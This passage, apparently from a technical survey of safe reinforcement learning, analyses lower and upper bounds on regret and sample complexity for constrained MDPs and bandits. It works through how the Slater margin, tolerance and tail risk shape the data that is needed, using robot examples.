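These numbers correct two errors in the published proof. Pacchiano and colleagues use a divergence of 2d² per play, and they assume that always playing the uncertain arm is optimal in the low-cost version, although mixing in the top arm raises the reward from 0.6 to 0.733. Neither error affects the theorem. The learner that relies on the safe arm loses 0.15 per round in either case. The corrected divergence is larger, but the resulting bound is still slightly higher than the one they state, because each play loses more than they count.

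Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, prove a bound of the same form for a harder setting, where every step must be safe and some states are unsafe. Over K episodes of H steps, regret is at least of order max(d′H√K, H/Δ_c²), up to logarithmic factors, where Δ_c is a safety parameter of the problem. Their learner must also know in advance which states each action can lead to. Otherwise it may enter an unsafe state or avoid a good action forever.

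### Margins that shrink as the number of rounds grows

A 1/d² term doesn't grow with T, so for a fixed problem it eventually becomes negligible next to √T. Pacchiano and colleagues instead consider the case where the margin is small compared with the number of rounds.

If d is of order 1/√T, then 1/d² is of order T. For example, with d = 5/√T and r₀ = 0.3, the bound is 0.7T/525, or about 0.0013 per round. This average does not fall as T increases, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret on all such problems. An even smaller margin makes the two versions harder to tell apart. The result means that T rounds are too few when the margin is about 1/√T. A learner facing one particular problem may still learn it eventually, because the hard problem is different for each value of T.

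The other example has a larger margin, d = 1/(√d′ T^(3/8)). Then 1/d² = d′T^(3/4), so if r₀ is at most 1/2, regret is at least of order d′T^(3/4). Without the constraint, a learner can achieve regret of order d′√T, so satisfying the constraint in every round increases regret by at least a factor of order T^(1/4).

With d′ = 4 and T = 100 million, T^(3/8) is 1,000 and the margin is 0.0005. Ignoring constants, d′√T is 40,000 and d′T^(3/4) is 4 million. With the constants included and r₀ = 0.3, the theorem gives a regret of at least 133,000. Average regret still goes to zero in this example, but no faster than T^(−1/4).

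### Separating the two margins

In these hard problems no arm has a lower cost than the safe arm, so d and ζ are equal. In practice the known policy may be barely safe even though much safer ones exist, as with the robot's baseline of 8.1. In October 2026, *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* gave a lower bound that treats the two margins separately (ζ is written as ρ in that paper). The setting is an episodic CMDP in which losses may change arbitrarily between episodes and costs come from a fixed distribution.

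The theorem covers d ≤ ζ ≤ 1/8 and T ≥ 1/(dζ). Take any algorithm that, on every problem with these margins, is safe in all T episodes with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is at most 1/16. On some problem with one state and three actions, its regret is then at least of order

√T/ζ + 1/(dζ)

with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ.

The √T/ζ term comes from the same argument as the bound for learners whose total violation must stay small. The learner can't tell whether the best arm is over the cap, so it has to keep playing safer arms. The most efficient of these is the safest arm, which has a margin of ζ, so this term doesn't depend on the baseline margin.

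The 1/(dζ) term is the cost of finding a better policy than the baseline. It comes from two versions of another problem:

| Arm | Loss | Cost, version A | Cost, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1/2 − d | 1/2 − d |
| Left | 0 | 1/2 − ζ | 1/2 + 2ζ |
| Right | 0 | 1/2 + 2ζ | 1/2 − ζ |

One of the new arms is ideal, with no loss and a large margin, while the other is well over the cap. Let p be the total probability of playing either of them. If a policy is safe in both versions, its two expected costs add up to at most 1. This sum is 1 − 2d + (ζ + 2d)p, so

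p ≤ 2d/(ζ + 2d)

When d is much smaller than ζ, this limit is about 2d/ζ. Each play of a new arm gives evidence of order ζ², because its possible costs differ by 3ζ. The evidence per round is therefore of order (d/ζ) × ζ² = dζ, so the learner needs about 1/(dζ) rounds to find out which arm is safe. It loses at least 2/3 in each of these rounds because it mostly plays the baseline.

A learner could play the left arm more often before the data distinguish the two versions. This would be harmless in version A but would violate the constraint in version B. Because the learner cannot yet tell the versions apart, it takes this risk with nearly the same probability in both. The proof considers only the rounds up to the first policy that is unsafe in either version and limits the total divergence up to that point to 1/8, so the two probabilities differ by at most 1/4. An algorithm that is safe with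 probability 1 − δ in each version therefore takes this risk with probability at most 1/4 + 2δ.

The next table shows the effect of d when ζ = 0.1. Each play of a new arm then adds a divergence of about 0.19, so reaching a total of 1 takes about 5.3 plays.

| Baseline margin d | Largest probability of playing a new arm | Rounds for 5.3 plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 33% | 16 |
| 0.01 | 17% | 32 |
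| 0.001 | 2.0% | 270 |
| 0.0001 | 0.20% | 2,700 |

The constant in the proof is much smaller. For d = 0.001 it guarantees a regret of only about 9 from this source.

Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal when T = 1/d². For smaller T, the weak baseline accounts for most of the bound. Once T exceeds 1/d², √T/ζ is the larger term and d has little effect on the bound.

### Reaching the bound without knowing the Slater margin

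The same paper gives an algorithm, MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), whose regret matches the lower bound in T, d and ζ up to logarithms. It knows d but not ζ. It first searches for a safer baseline:

1. It computes an optimistic estimate of the largest possible margin, which with high probability is no lower than ζ, and the policy that would achieve it.
2. It computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's margin.
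3. If either the original baseline's margin or the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, it stops and keeps that policy as its baseline.
4. Otherwise it mixes the new policy with the original baseline, as safety requires, until it has one more episode of data from the new policy, and then repeats the process.

The final baseline has a margin of at least ζ/2. From then on, the algorithm runs S-OPS, a method from Stradi and colleagues that mixes optimistically chosen policies with a safe baseline. S-OPS has regret of order √T divided by the baseline's margin, or √T/ζ here.

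The search needs about 1/ζ² exploratory episodes to estimate a margin to within a fraction of ζ. Each one requires a wait proportional to the policy's possible excess over the cap, divided by d. This excess shrinks as the estimates improve, so over N exploratory episodes the excesses add up to order √N, which is 1/ζ for N = 1/ζ². The search therefore takes about 1/(dζ) episodes, which matches the lower bound. If every wait were about 1/d episodes, the total would be 1/(dζ²).

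Earlier methods kept the original baseline throughout. For example, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a regret bound of order √T/d + 1/d² for small d. With d = 0.001, ζ = 0.1 and T = 100 million, √T/d is 10 million, while √T/ζ + 1/(dζ) is 110,000, again ignoring constants.

MA-OPS needs an upper bound on the baseline's cost before it starts. Pacchiano and colleagues show how a learner can estimate an unknown margin by repeatedly playing the safe action, but this takes about 1/d² rounds. In the same example, that is a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for the search. A known safe policy could therefore be much less useful when its margin is unknown, although this comparison doesn't rule out a faster method.

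### Why 1/(dζ) is consistent with 1/d²

The two bounds describe different families of problems, so the newer one is not weaker, even though 1/(dζ) is never larger than 1/d². Pacchiano and colleagues fix only the safe action's margin d, so the Slater margin ζ in their worst case can be anything from d upward. The worst choice is ζ = d, where 1/(dζ) equals 1/d².

The learner is also slow for different reasons in the two constructions. In the bandit of Pacchiano and colleagues, the uncertain arm exceeds the cap by only 2d, so the learner can play it up to a third of the time. But the small margin also makes the possible costs nearly equal, so each play gives evidence of order d². In the newer construction, the costs are farther apart and each play gives evidence of order ζ², but the learner can explore only about 2d/ζ of the time.

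The two bounds also apply to different measures of regret. Pacchiano and colleagues give a lower bound on expected regret, which a few very bad runs could make large. The newer bound holds with constant probability, so high regret is common. It also implies a bound of the same order on expected regret, because regret is never negative in the problems its proof uses. The difference in measures therefore doesn't explain the different exponents.

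### Is the quadratic exponent optimal?

Pacchiano and colleagues left open whether the quadratic dependence on τ − c₀ in their lower bound is optimal. It is now known to be optimal for the part of the regret that doesn't grow with T, in bandits with finitely many arms and CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, when the constraint applies to each round's expected cost. If only d is known, that part scales as 1/d² in the worst case, and the guarantee for MA-OPS rules out a higher power, up to logarithmic factors. If ζ stays fixed while d shrinks, that part grows linearly in 1/d.

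The earlier lower bound was also too low because its √T term did not contain the margin. With ζ = d, the newer bound contains √T/d, which is at least as large as 1/d² whenever T ≥ 1/d². In the example with a margin of order T^(−3/8), this raises the lower bound on regret from order T^(3/4) to order T^(7/8) for a fixed number of features. With T = 100 million and a margin of 0.0005, the newer proof shows that regret is at least 625,000 with constant probability.

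The newer lower bound also applies to linear contextual bandits, since its three-armed problems are linear bandits over mixtures with fixed losses. The algorithms of Pacchiano and colleagues have regret of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/d)d′√T, up to logarithms, so when ζ = d the dependence on T and d is settled in the linear setting too. When ζ is much larger than d, their guarantee still contains √T/d, and MA-OPS doesn't cover linear features with infinitely many actions. The best joint dependence on d and ζ therefore remains open in the linear setting. How the margins combine with the number of features, states or actions is also open, because the newer lower bound uses only one state and three arms.

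## Worst cases and individual problems

A minimax lower bound shows that some problem with a given Slater margin ζ is hard, but another problem with the same margin can be thousands of times easier. A small margin can increase both the number of samples needed to find any policy that satisfies the constraint and the number of further samples needed to find one that also earns within ε of the best reward V*. Rewards don't affect the first number. The second depends on the dual variable λ* and can vanish even when ζ is tiny.

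### Finding any feasible policy

Suppose the learner only has to return a policy with V_c(π) ≥ b. The best achievable constraint value is b + ζ, so any such policy is within ζ of the best. The learner has therefore solved an unconstrained problem, with c as the reward, to an accuracy of ζ. The lower bound for unconstrained problems then suggests that this takes

SA/((1−γ)³ζ²)

samples, whatever the rewards are.

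No paper on CMDPs seems to state this bound, and the short argument for it has a gap. The hard problems usually used to prove the unconstrained bound have different best values, because one has a single good option and each of the others adds a slightly better one. If a threshold is feasible in the first problem, the original good option meets it in all of them, so a learner could pick that option without any data.

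A more symmetric family closes the gap. It uses the loops from the lower bound for strict feasibility, without the safe exits, and each loop gives a constraint reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, every loop has length 50 except one, which has length 51. All the problems share a threshold of 50.5 and a margin of 0.5, whichever loop is longer. A policy satisfies the constraint only if it enters the longer loop at least half the time.

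If the algorithm runs on a problem where every loop has length 50 and stops after a fixed number of samples, it still returns a policy, even though no policy is feasible. At most two loops can each get at least half of that policy's probability, and the samples have to cover all SA loops. If the total number of samples is far below SA/((1−γ)³ζ²), some loop gets few samples and is rarely favored by the policy. Lengthening that loop by 2ζ would hardly change the algorithm's behavior, so the algorithm would fail on the resulting problem.

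In this example, the evidence measure k from the earlier proof reaches 1 after about 64,000 samples of a loop. The earlier proof required 153 million samples with the same margin and ε = 0.1, because the learner also had to achieve a near-optimal reward.

The feasibility bound is tight up to logarithmic factors. Vaswani and colleagues' procedure for estimating ζ uses about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) samples, and when it stops, the policy with the highest estimated constraint value satisfies the constraint.

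*Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues, 2024) proves a closely related bound for bandits. The task is to decide whether any action satisfies a set of unknown linear constraints. With n arms and a margin of ζ, every reliable test needs at least order n/ζ² samples on some feasible problem. The paper's hard problems also share a threshold, since they differ only in which arm is the good one. For linear actions with n features, the paper's test needs at most about n²/ζ² samples when the permitted error probability δ is moderate.

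Earlier theory did not include the factor n because it covered only the limit of very small δ. In that limit, a feasible problem takes about 2 log(1/δ)/ζ² samples regardless of the number of arms, because once the learner has found a good arm, it only has to keep sampling that arm to become more certain. If no arm is feasible, the learner has to become certain about every arm, so the number of samples depends on the number of arms.

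Establishing feasibility can also take far fewer samples than in the worst case. A learner that already knows a safe policy needs no samples for this. A learner choosing between one arm at b + 0.05 and another at b − 5 needs only a handful to tell them apart, provided it knows that some arm is feasible. Without that knowledge, it has to check that the better arm is above b, which takes on the order of 1/ζ² samples.

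### What near-optimal reward adds

Gangrade and colleagues illustrate why the best policy is harder to find than a feasible one. A crowdsourcing manager wants as much work as possible at a required quality. To show that the requirement is achievable, the manager only has to test the best workers, who meet it easily. But there are few of them, so maximizing output also requires workers whose quality is close to the requirement, and checking those workers takes many more samples.

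In a CMDP, the loss in reward comes from raising the threshold. The algorithms with the best known strict rates set their sample size as if λ* were of order H/ζ, so they collect the worst-case number of samples on every problem.

The error bounds of Vaswani and colleagues also imply a problem-dependent guarantee that they don't state. Suppose the learner takes N samples per state-action pair, sets Δ slightly above its estimation error, which is of order √(H³/N), and runs the usual algorithm with a threshold of b + Δ. Suppose also that Δ is below ζ/4.

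As before, the raised threshold ensures that the returned policy satisfies the true constraint. The algorithm could also have chosen the best policy for a true threshold of b + 2Δ, whose estimated constraint value is at least b + Δ. With v(b) again the best reward at threshold b, the loss is therefore at most

v(b) − v(b + 2Δ) + (a constant) × Δ.

Let G = V* − V_r(π_c) be the reward gap between the best policy and the safest one. Because v is concave, it drops by at most 2ΔG/ζ between b and b + 2Δ. Keeping the total loss below ε takes

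SAH³ × max{1/ζ², 1/ε², G²/(ε²ζ²)}

samples, up to constants and logarithms. The first term is the feasibility cost, the second is the usual cost of learning without a constraint, and the third is the reward cost. In the worst case G is of order H, which gives the familiar strict rate. But if the safest policy is within ε of the best, the third term is no larger than the first.

The difference can be large, as in the warehouse robot example. With a required uptime of 9.9, the margin is 0.1, the best reward is 2.06 and the safest policy earns 2, so G = 0.06. For ε = 0.1, the three terms in the maximum are 100, 100 and 36. The worst-case rate replaces the maximum with H²/(ε²ζ²), which is 1,000,000.

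The learner doesn't know G in advance, but it could solve its estimated model at thresholds b − Δ and b + Δ and keep sampling until the two rewards are close.

### Three bandits with the same margin

Suppose a bandit has two arms with known rewards. One arm has a constraint value of b + ζ and the other b − 3ζ, where ζ = 0.05, but the learner doesn't know which is which. A policy satisfies the constraint only if it plays the safer arm at least 75% of the time, so no policy satisfies it in both cases. Each observation of a constraint value has normal noise with variance 1.

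The table shows three versions of this bandit, in which the riskier arm always earns 10. The last two columns give the number of observations needed to determine the value of the safer arm with an error probability of 5%.

| Reward of safer arm | V* | λ* | Samples to find the safer arm | Further samples, ε = 0.1 | Further samples, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 271 | 0 | 0 |
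| 9.98 | 9.985 | 0.1 | 271 | 0 | 69,000 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 50 | 271 | 1.6 million | 15 billion |

When both arms earn 10, the learner can always play the safer arm once it has found it. That leaves only the difficulty of achieving feasibility, which doesn't depend on ε.

When the safer arm's reward is 9.98, always playing it earns 0.005 less than the best mixture. This is good enough for ε = 0.1, so the learner again needs only the samples required to establish feasibility. For ε = 0.001, it has to mix in the riskier arm, which requires a more accurate estimate of the safer arm's slack.

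When the safer arm earns nothing, the learner faces the same kind of trade-off as in the earlier two-arm example. For ε = 0.1, the learner may play the safer arm at most 76% of the time. But if that arm's constraint value were b + 0.0473 instead of b + 0.05, the learner would have to play it slightly more than 76% of the time to satisfy the constraint. Telling these two values apart takes about 1.6 million observations.

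If the margin were ten times smaller, finding the safer arm would take about 27,000 samples in all three bandits. For ε = 0.1, the third bandit would need another 160 million samples, and the first two would still need no additional ones.

### When the margin is zero

If ζ = 0, only policies with the largest possible constraint value are feasible, and the worst-case feasibility cost is infinite. The earlier example of why offline learners need Slater's condition applies here too. One arm meets the threshold exactly and the other misses it by η. For any fixed number of samples, η can be too small for the samples to reveal which arm meets the threshold.

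A particular problem with no margin can still be easy. If η = 0.5, 44 observations are enough to find the better arm with an error probability of 5%. But the learner has to know that a feasible policy exists, because no amount of data can distinguish a value of exactly b from one slightly below it.

Ties are worse. Suppose both arms have a constraint value of exactly b, and one gives a reward of 10 and the other gives 0. The best policy always plays the arm with reward 10. But if that arm's constraint value were any lower, only the other arm would be feasible. An algorithm that is reliable on all these problems therefore can't commit to the higher-reward arm after any finite number of samples, even though doing so would be correct here.

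The dual variable can be finite even when ζ is zero. If the robot's required uptime is 10, the bound H/ζ is infinite, but λ = 0.6 and every larger value minimize the dual function. The difficulty is that the learner can't raise the threshold at all, because no policy has an uptime above 10.

### Gaps between corners

Theorists usually describe the difficulty of an individual bandit by its gaps, the differences between the best arm and the others. A large gap lets the learner rule out an arm quickly. This approach doesn't carry over directly to constrained problems, where the best policy is often a mixture and other mixtures come arbitrarily close to it.

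Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, compare the corners of the set of feasible occupancy measures instead. They consider how much the best reward falls when the agent may not use certain state-action pairs, and how much the dual value rises when the learner ignores certain constraints. Their Δ is the square of the smallest nonzero change. (It has nothing to do with the shift in the threshold above.)

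With a generative model, their algorithm first identifies which state-action pairs the best policy uses and which constraints bind. It then solves the corresponding linear equations again and again as data arrive. After each round it subtracts the observed costs from the remaining budget, so that later rounds compensate for earlier errors. This gives logarithmic regret and a sample complexity of order

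log²(1/ε)/(Δε),

leaving out the other constants. For a fixed problem and small enough ε, this is far below the worst-case 1/ε².

Jiang and Ye's guarantee allows each constraint to be violated by up to ε, so it concerns relaxed feasibility, but their bound still depends on the margin. They assume that every state has a null action that consumes nothing, so with a single constraint the margin equals the whole budget α, and the bound has α² in the denominator. The worst-case bound for relaxed feasibility has no such factor. Jiang and Ye's bound also grows when the best policy uses some state-action pair only rarely, or when the linear equations are nearly degenerate.

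### Why large gaps are not enough

The theorem of Jiang and Ye doesn't give a failure probability, and a small example from *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) suggests that the theorem's rate can hold only on average over many runs. The learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 and wants it as large as possible, subject to ax ≤ 1/4. The unknown a is either (1 + κ)/2 or (1 − κ)/2, so the best x is 1/(2(1 + κ)) or 1/(2(1 − κ)), respectively.

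The other corners are easy to rule out, since x = 0 gives zero reward and x = 1 clearly violates the constraint. But the two possible optimal points are only about κ apart, and the learner needs on the order of 1/κ² observations to tell which one is optimal.

When κ = 4ε, no single x is within ε of the best and within ε of the limit in both cases. A learner that must succeed with high probability in each run therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, even though the gaps between corners stay large. A rate of about 1/ε is possible only if runs that overshoot can offset runs that fall short. The problem is also a one-state CMDP with a null action, where x is the probability of not taking that action.

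Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama use the example to prove that when κ is of order 1/√T, every algorithm has either regret or positive violation of order √T on one of the two problems. If the learner knew the constraint, the same gaps would allow logarithmic regret.

Their algorithm, DOSLB (Doubly-Optimistic Safe Linear Bandit), picks the action with the highest plausible reward among those that might be safe. Its regret, counting only the rounds that earn less than the optimum, is of order log² T. Total violation can grow like √T, but the part that exceeds any fixed tolerance grows only like log² T. The algorithm doesn't need a known safe action, though the analysis assumes a unique, nondegenerate optimum.

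Their bounds depend on a gap Ξ, which measures how unsafe or inefficient the wrong corners are. The Slater margin doesn't appear explicitly in the bounds, but it can limit Ξ. In the three bandits above, one wrong corner is always playing the riskier arm, which misses the constraint by only 3ζ. In the third bandit this makes Ξ at most 3ζ, and the bound on the number of rounds spent near wrong corners grows like 1/Ξ².

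### Choosing a single arm

Gaps are more useful when the learner has to return one arm instead of a mixture. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) gives each arm an optimality gap, which is how much less the arm earns than the best safe arm, and a safety gap, which is its distance from the safety limit. The paper's algorithm rules out each arm using whichever gap is easier to detect.

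In their main example, the best arm is comfortably safe, a second arm earns nearly as much but is very unsafe, and a third is only slightly unsafe but earns little. The learner shows that the second arm is unsafe and that the third is worse than the best. It never has to resolve the second arm's small optimality gap or the third arm's small safety gap. If the best arm clears the limit by 0.2 and the two gaps that matter are both 0.5, the number of samples is of order

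(1/0.2² + 1/0.5² + 1/0.5²) log(1/δ) = 33 log(1/δ).

The first term comes from having to show that the best arm is safe. It depends on that arm's slack, not on the Slater margin, so it can be large even if some other arm is very safe.

Camilleri and colleagues let the returned arm exceed the safety limit by ε, so the learner never has to resolve a safety gap smaller than ε. In the worst case, the problem is then no harder than finding the best arm without a constraint, up to logarithmic factors. This approach doesn't extend to mixtures that must satisfy the constraint exactly, because the best mixture has no slack when the constraint binds, so the corresponding term would be infinite.

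### Is there an instance-optimal theory?

An algorithm is instance-optimal if it uses about as few samples on each problem as any reliable algorithm could. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2023) studies this standard for bandits with known constraints. It defines a characteristic time, which depends on how hard it is to tell the best corner of the feasible set from its neighbors. An algorithm that must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ needs an expected number of samples of at least this time multiplied by roughly log(1/δ).

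Das and Basu (2024), in *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints*, extend this approach to constraints that the learner has to estimate. The learner should return a feasible mixture whose reward is within r of the best. They assume some policy has slack and analyze the limit as δ goes to zero. One of their algorithms, LAGEX, matches the characteristic time in that limit. Their bound for the other, LATS, is 1 + s times the characteristic time, where s is the ratio of the best policy's largest slack to its smallest across the constraints. If any constraint binds, the smallest slack is zero and the bound for LATS is infinite.

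Das and Basu define success as exact feasibility, but their result for LAGEX can't hold in general under that definition. The characteristic time treats the constraints as known, so it measures only the difficulty of learning the rewards. In the third bandit above, rewards of 10 and 0 are so easy to tell apart that the characteristic time corresponds to less than one sample, even if the learner has to estimate them. Learning the constraint still takes many thousands of samples. Their algorithms also choose the returned policy from an optimistic set that contains every feasible policy and some infeasible ones. When the constraint binds, the best policy in that set usually violates it slightly.

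| Result | What the learner returns or limits | Violation allowed | Role of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Ye | A CMDP policy | Up to ε | 1/α², where α is the budget |
| Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama | Regret and violation during learning | √T in total | Can enter through the gap Ξ |
| Camilleri and colleagues | A single arm | Up to ε | The best arm's own slack, down to ε |
| Das and Basu | A mixture of arms | None by definition, but the proof doesn't secure this when a constraint binds | Assumed to be positive; the bound for LATS contains a ratio of slacks |

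An instance-optimal theory of strict feasibility for CMDPs therefore doesn't seem to exist yet. The bound with the reward gap G is a step toward one, but its algorithm still samples every state and action equally often. In the robot example, a learner that knows the robot can't do anything useful once it has broken would need no data about the broken state.

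## What the bounds mean for tightly constrained safety problems

A safety limit is tight when even the safest available policy barely meets it. The published rates imply that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to meet such a limit without any violation depends on the permitted reward loss ε and the Slater margin ζ only through their product, so halving either one has the same effect. About the same number is needed to meet the limit with a tolerance of εζ/H, where H is the largest possible return.

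### Trading reward for margin

The strict rate is SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). Halving the margin ζ quadruples it, and doubling the permitted reward loss ε divides it by four. With a fixed data budget, the reward loss that the theory guarantees is therefore proportional to 1/ζ, so it doubles if a team tightens its limit enough to halve the margin.

Accepting less reward reduces the number of samples needed only until ε exceeds the reward gap between the best policy and the safest one. Beyond that point, the safest policy is good enough, but finding a policy that meets the limit still takes on the order of SAH³/ζ² samples in the worst case.

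The best known strict algorithm needs about H⁶/(ε²ζ⁴) dual iterations, so halving ζ while doubling ε quadruples the number of iterations, even though the number of samples stays the same.

### The equivalent tolerance

The following comparison is a derivation from the published bounds, not a theorem from one of the papers. The relaxed algorithm with accuracy τ needs about SAH³/τ² samples. Setting this equal to the strict rate gives

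SAH³/τ² = SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), and so τ = εζ/H = ε(1−γ)ζ

Up to constants and logarithms, meeting the limit exactly with a reward loss of ε takes as many samples as meeting it to within εζ/H. In normalized units, this tolerance is ε_n ζ_n, which is also the accuracy to which Vaswani and colleagues say a learner must estimate the constraint value.

The relaxed algorithm with accuracy τ also brings the reward to within τ of the best, which is more than the strict standard asks for. As Vaswani and colleagues note, the permitted reward loss and the permitted violation don't have to be equal. Suppose that the reward loss may be ε and the violation may be τ, with τ no larger than ε. The learner can run the relaxed algorithm with accuracy τ if τ is above εζ/H, and the strict algorithm otherwise. It then needs about

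SAH³/max(τ, εζ/H)²

samples. The hard problems behind the strict lower bound, adapted to a fixed tolerance, give the same rate as long as τ is well below ζ. In the worst case, then, permission to miss the limit by less than εζ/H saves almost nothing. Above that level, each doubling of the tolerance divides the number of samples by four.

The table applies these formulas to four margins. The last two columns assume a permitted reward loss of 1% of the largest possible return. All figures omit constant and logarithmic factors.

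| Normalized margin | Samples for exact satisfaction, relative to relaxed | Equivalent tolerance | Reward loss under exact satisfaction with only the relaxed number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 10⁴ | 0.01% | No useful guarantee |
| 0.001 | 10⁶ | 0.001% | No useful guarantee |

The large multipliers compare relaxed constraint satisfaction with exact satisfaction, which are very different standards. With a normalized margin of 0.001 and a tolerance of 1%, a policy can violate the limit by ten times the margin and still pass the relaxed test. The factor of a million applies to moving from that loose standard to exact satisfaction, and a smaller improvement in safety has a smaller multiplier.

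### A limit on incidents per trip

Suppose a delivery robot makes trips of 100 steps. Each step earns a reward of up to 1 and may cause an incident, which has a cost of 1. The operator allows an average of 0.6 incidents per trip, and the safest policy causes 0.5. The margin is 0.1 out of a possible 100, or 0.001 in normalized units. The operator is willing to lose 1 unit of reward per trip. Liu and colleagues study this episodic setting, where the expected cost per episode is capped, in their paper on online CMDPs.

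The multiplier for this margin is a million, but the relaxed standard with ε = 1 would allow 1.6 incidents per trip, which no operator with a limit of 0.6 would accept. The equivalent tolerance, 1 × 0.1/100 = 0.001, is a more useful number. It means that guaranteeing at most 0.6 incidents per trip takes about as many trips as guaranteeing at most 0.601, which would allow one more incident per thousand trips.

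Even evaluating one fixed policy this accurately takes a lot of data. If its number of incidents per trip follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.6, estimating that mean with a standard error of 0.001 takes 600,000 trips.

The worst-case formula gives a far larger number, 10¹² trips for every state-action pair. One reason is that it allows for a variance of order H² = 10,000 in the number of incidents per trip. The variance is much smaller when incidents are rare. A count between 0 and H with mean m has a variance of at most mH, which is 60 here, and the Poisson variance is only 0.6. The formula therefore probably overstates how much data this constraint requires, but it still shows how that amount changes when the operator changes the problem.

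| Change | Margin | Accuracy needed in the incident rate | Trips, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (limit of 0.6 met exactly, reward loss of 1) | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Tolerance of 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1/100 |
| Limit raised to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 1/4 |
| New safeguard lowers the safest rate to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 1/9 |
| Reward loss of 5 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1/25 |
| Any policy that meets the limit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/10,000 |

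### What each option gives up

A stated tolerance of 0.01 permits one more incident in a hundred trips. The operator could permit the same number by raising the limit to 0.61 and requiring exact satisfaction, but this would increase the margin only to 0.11 and reduce the number of trips by a factor of 1.2, compared with 100 for the stated tolerance.

The difference comes from the benchmark. With a tolerance, the operator compares the policy's reward with the best reward at a limit of 0.6. With the raised limit, the operator compares it with the best reward at 0.61, which could be up to 0.01 × H/ζ = 10 higher. A tolerance therefore saves data partly because it lowers the reward target. An operator who can't exceed 0.6 at all can use the same method by planning for a limit of 0.59 with a tolerance of 0.01. The policy then stays within the real limit, but the lower planning limit may reduce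 the reward by up to about 11. The reduction is much smaller if reward depends little on the limit.

Raising the limit to 0.7 directly weakens the safety requirement, and the new number may be hard to justify. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that when an unsafe event must never happen, any positive limit sets an arbitrary level of acceptable risk and turns part of the safety specification into a tuning parameter. The paper recommends a limit of zero instead.

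Since costs can't be negative, a zero limit leaves no margin, so the strict sample bound is infinite. The relaxed rate still applies, but it only guarantees a cost below the tolerance. Data can't guarantee more than this, because after n trips without an incident, an operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the incident rate is below about 3/n. For example, 3,000 trips without an incident are still consistent with a rate of 0.001.

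A new safeguard, such as an emergency brake or a handover to a human, is the only change in the table that can reduce the data requirement without giving up safety or reward. The old policies remain available, so the best achievable reward can't fall. If the robot had 10 actions in each state, an eleventh would increase the number of state-action pairs by 10%, while the larger margin would divide the bound by nine. But someone has to build the safeguard, and the learner has to find out how well it works. The worst-case bound may also fall by more than the amount of data the robot actually needs, because a safeguard that earns no reward can increase the margin without changing how much reward the robot loses near the limit.

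Lowering the reward target sacrifices performance but still requires the policy to meet the original limit exactly. In the extreme case, the operator accepts any policy that meets the limit, and finding one takes about one ten-thousandth of the trips. Estimating the margin takes about the same amount of data, so a team could first find such a policy and estimate the margin, then decide whether a better policy is worth the additional trips.

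Outside knowledge can help more than any of these changes, because the lower bounds assume that the learner must learn the relevant transition probabilities from samples. If engineers can supply a reliable model of what causes incidents, the learner mainly has to learn the rewards.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) tests this approach with shields, which block actions that the safety proofs don't cover. In one experiment, reducing the safety budget (the amount of risk allowed) from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁷ lowered the average return from 10.2 to 9.1, while crashes during training fell from 124 to zero. In another, the same reduction lowered the return from 10.1 to 6.6. Showing from trials alone that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ would take about 30 million trials without a failure. Shielding instead requires someone to write down the model and prove things about it, and the guarantee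 fails if the model is wrong.

### Average cost and the worst episodes

All of these guarantees concern expected cost, so the incident limit allows a policy that causes no incidents on most trips and many on a few.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times the limit.

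Single episodes may exceed the limit even under a high-probability guarantee, because the probability can refer to the randomness of learning and model sampling, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states for its own theorem.

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the difference is in practice. They trained five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated safety problems, and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit of 25. All but one of the policies also exceeded the limit on average. That policy had a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139, and it received far less reward than the best policies on the same task.

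An operator can control the cost of the worst episodes by tightening the limit on the mean cost. Since costs are never negative, the average over the worst tenth of episodes is at most ten times the overall mean, so a mean cost of at most 2.5 guarantees that the worst tenth averages at most 25. But tightening the limit also reduces the margin, which can turn a loosely constrained problem into a tightly constrained one. If the safest policy has a mean cost of 2, tightening the limit from 25 to 2.5 reduces the margin from 23 to 0.5 and multiplies the strict sample bound by about 2,100.

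Tetteh and Fleming strengthened the constraint in four ways on one navigation task, but none of the settings they measured brought the worst tenth of episodes within the limit. Returns fell toward zero, while the worst tenth still averaged more than about 130. On locomotion tasks, where the limit applies to speed, several methods kept the worst tenth within the limit and still earned high returns. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that whether a method can control the worst episodes depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Their own method's policy was safe in every episode on a running task, but in 7% of episodes on a button-pressing task. But every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so other differences between the two kinds of task could explain the result.

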